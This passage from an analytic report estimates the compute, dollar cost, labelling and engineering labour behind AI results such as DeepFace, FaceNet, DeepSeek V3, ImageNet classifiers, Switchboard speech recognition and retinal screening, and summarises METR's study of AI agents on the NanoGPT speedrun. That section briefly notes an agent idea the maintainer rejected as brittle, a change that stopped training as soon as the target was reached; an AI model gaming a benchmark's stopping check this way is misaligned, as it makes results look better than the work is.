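Before rounding, the rows add up to 518 million multiply-adds, or 1.04 billion FLOP for a forward pass. M2, the layer between C1 and C3, only takes the largest of neighbouring numbers, so it adds almost no compute.

The entry for C3 is uncertain because Taigman and colleagues print its filters as 9 × 9 × 16, but the layer before it produces 32 channels. If the 16 is right, each filter covers only half of the channels, and the total falls to 435 million multiply-adds.

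The other figures can be checked against the parameter count. In the last five rows, each parameter is used exactly once per image, so those rows also give the number of parameters in their layers. They add up to 119 million, and the two convolutional layers add only about 53,000. Taigman and colleagues report a total of more than 120 million, about 1% higher.

Training takes three times the compute of a forward pass, or 3.1 billion FLOP per image. One DeepFace network processed 62.7 million images in roughly 15 passes through its training data, which took about 1.95 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ with the smaller version of C3. The seven networks that the group trained from scratch for the 97.35% ensemble took about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ensemble's eighth network, which compares pairs, started from a trained network, and the researchers adjusted only its top two layers. It would have added a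 few percent to the total if it made a similar number of passes through its three million photographs.

The language-model shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per training example would have underestimated DeepFace's training compute. For 120 million parameters and 62.7 million images, it gives 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a quarter of the full count. The formula counts each parameter as used once per example, but DeepFace's convolutional layers use each of theirs thousands of times.

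### Does the count fit the three days?

Training one network took three days, or 259,200 seconds, so the hardware must have sustained about 0.75 trillion FLOP a second. Taigman and colleagues say they used GPUs but not which model or how many. The Nvidia Tesla K40, a leading card for this work at the time, had a peak of about 4.3 trillion FLOP a second in 32-bit arithmetic. If they used one K40, its utilisation would have been about 17%.

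That utilisation is low for a large modern run but plausible for early software. The layers with separate filters would also have slowed training, because the card has to fetch tens of millions of parameters from memory and use each one only once per photograph. Someone who knew only that training took three days, and assumed one K40 at 30 to 50% utilisation, would have estimated between 3.3 and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This is 1.7 to 2.9 times the count, just inside Epoch AI's narrowest band. Assuming four cards would have made the estimate 7 to 11 times the count.

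The finished network's speed gives another check. Taigman and colleagues report that a forward pass took 0.18 seconds on one core of a 2.2 GHz Intel processor. With the FLOP count estimated here, that is about 2.5 FLOP per clock cycle. Intel's server cores of that period could do at most 16, so the true count can't be much more than six times the estimate.

The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for Chen and colleagues' smaller network, which trained for about four days on a Titan X. The card's peak is roughly 6 trillion FLOP a second, so at a utilisation of 17% (DeepFace's) to 50%, the run took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is apparently two to five times as much computation as one DeepFace network took, even though Chen and colleagues saved data and memory by using a ninth as many photographs and a twenty-fourth as many parameters.

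### Why FaceNet can't be pinned down

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) gives a full table of the network's layers but leaves out information needed to estimate compute by either method. It doesn't give the size of the CPU cluster, which ran for 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or the number of passes through the 100 to 200 million photographs.

Their table lists 1.6 billion "FLOPS" per image, but the unit is actually the multiply-add. The first layer has 110 × 110 positions and 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3, which makes 114 million multiply-adds, and the table gives 115 million for that layer. Each multiply-add is two operations, so a forward pass takes about 3.2 billion FLOP.

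At that rate, a single pass through the photographs would take 1 to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, five to ten times as much as training one DeepFace network, and twenty passes would take 2 to 4 × 10¹⁹. Estimating from the hardware gives an even wider range. If each core ran at the speed of the core used to time DeepFace, 100 cores would perform 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 1,000 hours, and 10,000 cores would perform 4 × 10²⁰ in 2,000 hours. Schroff and colleagues thank the team behind DistBelief, Google's system for spreading training over many machines, so they quite likely used a large cluster, but this isn't enough to calculate a single figure for the compute.

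Schroff and colleagues write that progress slowed drastically after 500 hours, although further training still improved the results significantly. Between half and three quarters of the running time therefore came after the slowdown, and a group satisfied with a slightly lower score could have stopped much earlier.

### From operations to dollars

Estimators price compute by converting FLOP into chip-hours and multiplying by a price per hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate chip-hours by dividing the FLOP by the product of the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. For the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, they assume a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second, utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

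At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, training one DeepFace network would cost about 44 cents, and training the ensemble of seven would cost about $3. DeepFace's unusual layers would probably run much less efficiently than a language model on such a chip, but even at 1% utilisation the seven networks would cost less than $80. These estimates exclude the cost of the 4.4 million labelled photographs.

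A company that owns its chips can instead spread the purchase price over their useful life, charge each training run for the hours it used, and add electricity. Epoch AI uses this method for the cost figures in its database, which are in 2023 dollars. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 and last four years, the hardware costs $1.14 an hour. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about 11 cents, for a total of $1.25. The rental prices above are 1.2 to 2.4 times as high because a rental company also has to pay for buildings, staff and idle machines and make a profit. If the owner's chip is idle half the time, its hardware cost per useful hour doubles.

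Two honest cost estimates for the same training run can therefore differ by a factor of two, even when they agree on what happened. A newcomer would have to spend more than either figure at the start, because both charge the project for only a fraction of the cluster's life, and someone has to buy the whole cluster first.

### What DeepSeek's figures leave out

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed cost breakdown for V3, a large language model it released in December 2024. The model's technical report lists 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for the main training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for the final tuning. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours cost $5.576 million. At the prices Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

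The figure is a final-run cost, as this report uses the term. DeepSeek labelled it carefully, writing that it covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the cluster. Many news stories still treated it as the cost of developing the model.

DeepSeek's figure for R1 covers even less. R1 is a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and DeepSeek built it by training V3 further. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, the company put this additional training at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000. Of these hours, 101,000 went on R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor that helped to produce training data for R1. A group without a finished V3 would have to pay for V3's training too to repeat the work, which brings the total to $5.87 million, twenty times the reported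 figure. Epoch AI's rule about pretrained networks prevents this omission in FLOP estimates, but no such rule binds a company reporting a cost in dollars.

### Chips, staff and experiments

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated what four large language models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, cost to develop. Hardware made up roughly half to two thirds of the total, research staff 29 to 49%, and energy 2 to 6%. An estimate based on chips and electricity alone could therefore miss nearly half of the cost. These were very large projects, and the share for staff is likely to be much higher in a project like DeepFace, where the computation was cheap.

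Experiments take up more of the computing budget than final training runs do. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

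These percentages are inexact. The companies reported what they spent on research compute, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' FLOP, using ranges for utilisation and price. They also had to guess how much compute went into Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4 to 23.5%. The percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP because they often leave chips idle between runs or after failures.

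If DeepSeek resembled these three companies, the $5.6 million for V3 would have come with $25 million to $58 million in research compute. It may well have spent less. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can learn from them which ideas work and skip many experiments, so final runs would make up a larger share of its compute spending. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

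Even research compute is only part of what a company spends. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in total in 2025, and the same reports give $4.1 billion for training models. Epoch AI could not separate out staff costs with the available data.

DeepFace is a smaller example of the same thing. Besides the networks in the ensemble, Taigman and colleagues report eight training runs that they made only to test the effects of data and depth. Five of these used smaller sets of photographs, and if each run made 15 passes through its set, the five would have added 27% to the ensemble's compute. Failed runs and others left out of a paper would add more, but the paper gives no way to estimate how much.

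### What developers disclose

Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models in late 2026. Epoch AI lists how many of them have an entry in each field, which shows how often the information needed to estimate compute is available.

| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
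| Passes through the data | 809 | 22% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Cost of compute | 225 | 6% |
| Utilisation | 63 | 2% |

The 38% includes Epoch AI's own estimates, so the share of developers who state their compute is lower. The hardware method hardly works without the training time, which is known for fewer than one model in six.

Developers of leading models now disclose less about how they train them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, chosen by Epoch AI for advances in performance, wide citation or historical importance. Developers released 80 of them without training code and 4 with fully open code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter count, dataset size or training duration. Stanford HAI still charts the growth of training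 compute using Epoch AI's estimates, but cautions that its comparison of American and Chinese models can't be fully substantiated because American developers have not reported their compute in recent years.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scorecard of the companies behind large general-purpose models, also lists training data and training compute among the topics on which companies disclose least. The companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in December 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). IBM scored 95 and was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index attributes the wide spread in scores to how much priority each company gives to transparency, so secrecy is at least partly a choice.

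The law has begun to require some disclosure, mostly about data. A California act in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted summaries of varying detail by the deadline, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets and violates free speech.

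Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document training compute and training time, and to publish a summary of the training data. Developers must give the compute figures to regulators on request but need not publish them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift towards non-public disclosure in both new laws and voluntary commitments.

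A regulator may therefore soon know much more than a forecaster about the compute used to train large models. Neither will learn much about models built for narrow tasks. A network that only compares faces, for example, is neither generative nor general-purpose, so neither set of rules covers it. Regulators and forecasters will still have to estimate its training compute from its architecture and the number of training photographs, if its developers publish those details.

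## How much engineering and labelling stands behind a result?

At current rental prices, the computation in DeepFace's ensemble would cost a few dollars. The labour would cost far more, because people had to write the alignment software, design the network and label the faces in 4.4 million photographs. Taigman and colleagues do not report how many hours this work took, and few papers on narrow tasks do. Outsiders have to estimate the effort from other evidence, such as how far a score drops when researchers remove one engineered part.

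### DeepFace without its alignment

Taigman and colleagues tested what their alignment software contributed on LFW.

| System | LFW accuracy | Errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, no alignment | 87.9% | 726 |
| 3D alignment, hand-designed features, no deep network | 91.4% | 516 |
| Deep network, 2D alignment only | 94.3% | 342 |
| Deep network, 3D alignment | 95.92% or 97.00% | 245 or 180 |

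The last row gives the scores without and with training on LFW's own pairs. The researchers don't say which condition the 94.3% belongs to, so the 3D step removed between 28% and 47% of the errors.

Without alignment, the deep network did worse than a system with no deep network, which turned each face to the front, described it with local binary patterns and passed the result to a standard classifier. Training on millions of labelled photographs did not make up for the lack of alignment. The comparison somewhat understates what a deep network can do without alignment, because parts of some unaligned faces fell outside the picture and this network's position-specific filters only make sense for aligned faces. A network designed for unaligned faces would probably have lost less accuracy.

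The same experiments allow a rough estimate of how much labelled data a piece of engineering can replace. On Facebook's own held-back photographs, the network's error was 8.7% with 3D alignment and 9.5% with 2D alignment. Doubling the training set from 2.2 to 4.4 million photographs cut the error from 10.9% to 8.7%. If the error fell smoothly between those two points, a network with 3D alignment would have reached 9.5% with about 3.4 million photographs, so using 3D rather than 2D alignment was worth about a million labelled photographs on that test. At the four cents a label that Kumar and colleagues paid, a million labels would cost $40,000, or about three months' pay for one of the engineers in the mango example. The 3D step was probably worth more on LFW, where it removed a larger share of the errors.

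Alignment also remained useful with more data. Based on the accuracies that Parkhi and colleagues list, FaceNet made about three times as many errors without its extra alignment step, even with up to 200 million training photographs.

### Who named the faces?

Labelling is easier to measure, because dataset builders sometimes report the work. For VGG Face, software did most of the labelling. The researchers downloaded more than 2,000 pictures of each celebrity from search engines, assumed that the top 50 results were correct, and used those to train a simple classifier. They then kept the 1,000 pictures of each person that the classifier rated highest, for a total of 2.6 million. In a last round of cleaning, annotators accepted or rejected the ranked pictures in whole blocks. The full VGG Face paper reports about 14 days of manual effort, ten of them spent on that last round. The network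 was more accurate, however, when trained on the larger set that had not gone through it.

The same Oxford group took longer over its next dataset. *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) reports three months for choosing names and 21 days for the final filtering, which left 3.31 million photographs. To choose the names, annotators looked at 100 search results for each of 500,000 public figures and kept the 9,244 whose results nearly all showed one person. A single annotator would have had less than four seconds per name, so a team probably did this work, but the number of person-days is unknown.

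*The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest account of labelling. Fifty annotators spent a month, or about four person-years in total, cleaning two million photographs from the film website IMDb, and kept 1.7 million. The researchers had first timed volunteers on three versions of the job. Volunteers drew boxes around the right person's face at a rate of 180 to 300 faces an hour, picked one face out of three at about 600 an hour, and answered yes or no to a single face at over 1,000 an hour. The yes-or-no version produced the most mistakes, so the team chose box-drawing. At that speed, two million photographs take between 6,700 and 11,100 hours, or 130 to 220 hours for each of the 50 annotators, which fits a month of full-time work.

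Labelling DeepFace's 4.4 million photographs by the same method would have taken 15,000 to 24,000 hours, or roughly 7 to 12 working years. Taigman and colleagues don't say who supplied the names or whether Facebook paid them.

Cleaning can reduce the number of photographs a network needs. Wang and colleagues cleaned parts of two large public datasets and found that training on these parts, 32% of one dataset and 20% of the other, worked about as well as training on the whole uncleaned dataset. Their abstract calls this a saving of "a few orders", but the figures imply a factor of three to five. VGG Face provides evidence against the benefit of cleaning, perhaps because its classifier had already removed many of the wrong pictures. Wang and colleagues estimate that over 30% of the labels are typically wrong in face datasets of more than a million images. An hour of manual cleaning probably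 helps most where the labels are worst.

### ImageNet and its 49,000 workers

ImageNet is the collection of object photographs on which AlexNet and many later networks trained. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, worked out early on what it would take to label by hand. As Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, explained, the plan had 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, and about three people would check every picture. At two pictures a second, this makes

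40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds,

or about 19 years. Those are years without sleep. In working years of 2,000 hours, the total is 83.

*Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports that students were the first to try labelling ImageNet. The team then considered letting software do part of the work, as VGG Face's builders later did, but objected that a machine-labelled dataset could be no better than the best algorithms of its day. In the summer of 2008 they turned to Mechanical Turk. ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, three million by December and 11 million by April 2010. Some of the engineering went into managing the workers. Because some of them did not read a category's definition or did not understand it, the team added links to reference pages and a quiz on each definition.

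The share of usable candidate pictures gives an estimate of the actual labour. For mammal categories, an average of 26% of the pictures that search engines returned showed the right animal. If that held for every category, 11 million usable pictures required about 42 million candidates and, with three checks each, 127 million judgements. At two judgements a second, this is nearly nine working years, and real workers were surely slower. Later groups that trained on ImageNet did none of this labelling because the dataset was free, so these years count as work the field did once and not as part of each group's own effort.

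### Person-years and author lists

Chess has one of the better-documented engineering histories. IBM's company history *Deep Blue* traces the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 to a student project at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. IBM hired two of the project's developers, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, in 1989. Joe Hoane joined in late 1990 and wrote the software that searched many positions in parallel. The Computer History Museum's *The core Deep Blue team* names these three as the core of the project. If they worked on nothing else, they put in about 22 person-years at IBM before the winning match.

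Much of that time went into hardware. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the chess chip took three years to design and then needed a major revision after the machine lost to Kasparov in 1996. Between the two matches, the team also improved the endgame databases and how the machine judged positions, and IBM hired more grandmasters to advise it. The 22 person-years exclude these advisers, the other IBM staff on the project, and the four years at Carnegie Mellon.

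OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It learned by playing against itself, so nobody had to label data, but engineers kept changing the program while it trained. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Training took up 180 days of those ten months, and the rest went to restarts and returns to earlier versions. The game's publisher sometimes changed the rules, and the team added features and altered the network as they learned what worked. Starting from scratch after each change would have been too expensive, so the engineers used a procedure they called surgery, which converts the trained parameters to fit a changed network or game while keeping the program's skill. When they enlarged the network, for example, they set the new parameters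 so that it would at first choose exactly the same moves as before.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes more than twenty successful "surgeries", about one every two weeks, which adapted a partly trained model to changes in the game or the code so that training could continue. Many other attempts failed. One change of game version came eight days before the match against the world champions. People also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment, and used their own knowledge of the game to design the rewards.

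The OpenAI Five paper has 25 authors. If all of them had worked full-time for the ten months, they would have put in about 21 person-years, almost as much as Deep Blue's core team of three. An author list doesn't show how long each person worked, and OpenAI's is alphabetical, so it doesn't show who did the most either. Author lists also leave people out. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet has six authors, while Li and Deng count 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries. Hsu is the only author of the article on Deep Blue's chips. Author counts are perhaps enough to tell a project of two people from one of fifty, but not to compare costs.

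### What does one more per cent cost?

In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an unusually direct attempt to estimate the cost of engineering. It studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and train the model until it predicts unseen web text to a set accuracy, but they may change nearly everything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

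Nobody had logged the hours, so METR estimated them in two ways. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1% saved. METR also had a language model read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. The model's estimates for the six records were well below the contributors' figures, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 to match. This gave about 16 hours per 1% saved for records since early 2025. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The whole contest up to April 2026 comes to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

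These numbers are very rough. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that alone puts the price of 1% between about $1,600 and $3,900. One contributor also said he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. Most of the counted hours went into ideas that failed.

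A change taken from published work took about two hours per 1% improvement, and an original one took about eight times as long. Early in the contest, when most improvements were borrowed, each 1% cost only about $200. That cost then stayed roughly level while contestants halved the time from three minutes to one and a half, although METR had expected it to rise as the easy ideas ran out. METR doubts that it would stay level over a wider range.

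### How the agents compared

METR then gave the same problem to six AI agents, language models that write code and run experiments without human help. Each started from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running the model and on chips for its experiments. METR's staff reran the agents' solutions many times, because training time varies by chance and an agent that keeps its best result will seem to improve even when it hasn't.

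METR summarises each agent by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than people only on smaller budgets. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress and had a horizon of zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest final improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

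The horizon depends heavily on how much 1% costs people. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if the cost is really $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but these accounted for only 50 to 60% of the time saved. He rejected some as brittle, such as a change that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data.

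### First-time cost when AI does the engineering

Developers have released stronger models since July, so the horizons are probably longer by now. METR's experiment also didn't test people working with agents, which is the usual arrangement. The evidence on how well that works is mostly self-reported. METR cites a survey estimate that AI makes researchers about twice as productive and an estimate of about four times from Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, and notes that both sources urge caution. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code its staff merged, but that doesn't mean they made eight times as much progress.

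If the fourfold figure were right and applied to the mango grader, the engineers' pay would fall from $600,000 to $150,000 and the first-time cost from $742,000 to $292,000, a saving of about 60%. The final-run cost would still be $2,000, so a forecaster who followed only published training costs would miss the change. The saving would be smaller at a large laboratory, where staff account for less than half of a model's cost. Extra computation might also use up some of the saving, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, while the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records.

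The effort needed to reproduce a result may fall sooner than the effort needed to achieve it first. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and applied improvements published after that date, which it had evidently seen in training. METR therefore did not count those runs as evidence of original research, but the same recall would help a group that only wants to reproduce a known result.

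## What did it take in image classification, speech recognition and medical imaging?

The compute, data and engineering that face verification needed may not be typical of narrow tasks. Programs also matched or approached a human baseline at classifying photographs of objects in 2015, and at transcribing telephone speech and detecting disease in photographs of the retina in 2016. Developers trained neural networks for all three tasks, but the tasks needed labels from very different groups of people.

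### One annotator's score on ImageNet

In the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, programs name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories that include about 120 breeds of dog. A program may give five answers per image, and its top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matches the label. Contestants get about 1.2 million labelled training images, and the organisers keep the labels of the 100,000 test images secret.

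The usual human baseline, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), for which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues tested two people. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and made 76 errors. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list, so practice matters. At about one image a minute, the first person's practice and testing took some 33 hours.

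A score from one person on 1,500 images is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, which accounts for the choice of images but not the choice of person. On 204 images that both people labelled, at least one was right 97.6% of the time. This overstates how well a pair could do, because it allows them ten answers per image between them and assumes that somebody knows which to trust.

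People without practice do much worse. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, with error rates from 11 to 26% and a median of 19%. AlexNet had already beaten that median in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%, so here too the date when AI reached human level depends on who takes the test.

### The first networks below 5.1%

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by a Microsoft team (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), reported a top-5 error of 4.94%. That rate would mean 74 errors on 1,500 images, against the annotator's 76, so the two are effectively tied. The score came from combining six networks, and the best single network had an error of 5.71%. The team cautioned that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Their system still missed 38% of the images labelled "spotlight",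 many of which people would find easy.

They don't state their training compute, but they give everything needed to count it. Their largest network performs 5.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per image. Adding up the layers of a smaller one shows that each "operation" is a multiply-add, or two FLOP. With the usual factor of three for training, and about 80 passes through the data, the largest network took

2 × 3 × 5.3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.2 million × 80 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

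The smaller networks took 1.1 to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. If the two that the paper doesn't list separately were about the same size, all six together took about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The reported training times fit this count. One of the smaller networks needed 2.6 seconds for each batch of 128 images on four Nvidia K20 cards, so 80 passes through the training set would take 23 days, within the three to four weeks that He and colleagues report. The cards would have run at about 40% of their peak speed.

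The ImageNet result took about 65 times as much computation as DeepFace's ensemble but used fewer labelled photographs. At the rental prices used for DeepFace, the six final runs would now cost about $200. Later in 2015, the same group reduced a single network's error rate to 4.49%, according to AI Impacts.

### What if the answer key is wrong?

Russakovsky and colleagues found only five wrong labels in their sample of 1,500 images, or 0.3%. Later checks found more. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reported that annotators who were shown 10,000 images never chose the official label for 150 of them (1.5%). In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set, a separate group of 50,000 images that developers use to check their work. Recent programs had improved much less when scored with the new labels than with the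 old ones.

In the most thorough and most recent check, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to recheck the whole validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show no object from any category. A third of the images show objects from more than one category. Stricter standards probably explain some of the increase since 2014, because the team rewrote category definitions and checked animals against photographs that experts had identified.

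Errors on this scale limit what a score can measure. The original label is wrong for 4,150 of the 48,114 images that show a valid object, so a program that gave one correct answer for every image would score at most 91.4% by the original labels. EVA-02, the most accurate network in the comparison, scores 91.3% by those labels, but it scores only 91.4% by the corrected ones, which means it still gets 8.6% of the images wrong. It must have matched the wrong original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled images, presumably because it had learned the same mistakes from the training set.

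GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 72.5% with the original labels and 77.6% with the corrected ones. It gained more because it had not been fitted to ImageNet's labels. In 2026, small differences between the best specialised networks on this test are weak evidence of which is better at recognising objects.

### Switchboard and two measurements of people

Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of words a transcriber gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The best-known test of conversational speech dates from 2000 and has two parts. Switchboard has 2.1 hours of telephone calls between strangers discussing a set topic, and CallHome has 1.6 hours of friends and relatives talking freely. Each part has about 21,500 words.

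Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4% in transcribing conversational speech, but a Microsoft team could trace the figure only to a "personal communication", so it measured the rate itself (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, where one person transcribed them and a second corrected the result. One week the team added the test recordings without comment. The transcribers made slightly more errors than Microsoft's system, and the team announced human parity.

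IBM researchers doubted the figure for human performance and hired their own transcribers (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). Three people with good records on past projects transcribed the speech, and a fourth checked their work.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
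| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcribers, average of three | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system made about 20 fewer word errors on Switchboard than the human transcripts it was compared with. Compared with IBM's best transcriber, it would have made about 150 more on Switchboard and 900 more on CallHome. Saon and colleagues concluded that nobody had reached human parity on Switchboard yet and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

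Much of the disagreement about CallHome comes from omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and the checker spent up to two more. Xiong and colleagues don't report how long Microsoft's transcribers took, but suggest that pressure to be productive may have led them to skip words. Microsoft probably measured ordinary commercial transcription, which is less careful than the work IBM measured.

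The Switchboard part also favours programs. Of its 40 speakers, 36 appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight conversations, so a network can learn their voices before the test. Both systems did much worse on CallHome, whose style of speech is rare in the training data.

### Two thousand hours of telephone calls

Microsoft trained its speech recognition system on about 2,000 hours of transcribed calls, and IBM trained its system on 1,975 hours. Both also used text to teach their systems which words tend to follow one another. Microsoft's text included 191 million words from the web.

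Extra training speech helped most where the test was least like the training data. When Xiong and colleagues trained one network on 300 hours of speech, its error was 7.7% on Switchboard and 17.0% on CallHome. With 2,000 hours, the error was 6.6% and 12.5%, so nearly seven times the speech removed 14% of the errors on Switchboard and 26% on CallHome. Better methods reduced Switchboard errors more than the extra speech did. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier IBM system with an error of 8.0% after training on 2,000 hours. Two years later, IBM had removed nearly a third of those errors with about the same amount of speech.

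Neither company published its training compute, but the compute for one of IBM's networks can be estimated from its design. The network has about 43 million parameters and uses each of them once for every hundredth of a second of speech. The training data contains 700 million of these intervals, and 14 passes through it take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. IBM reports that training took two weeks on one Nvidia K80 card, which could plausibly have done that much computation in that time.

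Microsoft's system used much more compute. One pass through the 2,000 hours of audio would take its slowest listed network 1,200 hours on one Titan X card. The number of passes is unknown, but assuming 3 to 15 passes and 17 to 50% utilisation, training this network took between 1.3 × 10¹⁹ and 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The final system combined it with several other networks, so the total may have been up to twice that. Each network took one to three weeks to train, even with the work spread over many cards.

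OpenAI later trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, about 340 times as much as Microsoft had used. Whisper handles dozens of languages and many kinds of recording, so the size of its training set reflects that range rather than what Switchboard requires. Researchers also kept developing more specialised systems for conversational speech, and *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites a paper published after Microsoft's work that claimed "super-human performance".

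### Retinal photographs and a panel of ophthalmologists

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye, and a grader decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist. A Google team trained a program to make this decision (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016, *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*). The program's sensitivity is the share of images needing referral that it catches, and its specificity is the share of the other images that it clears.

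A panel of ophthalmologists supplied both the right answers and the human baseline. Eight graded the larger test set of 9,963 photographs, and seven graded a second set of 1,748. Google had chosen them because they were the most consistent when grading the same image twice. An image counted as needing referral if at least half the panel thought so.

On the larger set, the researchers first chose a threshold meant to give the program about the same specificity as ophthalmologists. The program caught 617 of the 683 images needing referral (90.3%) and wrongly flagged 150 of the other 8,105. At a more sensitive threshold, it caught 97.5% but wrongly flagged about 535.

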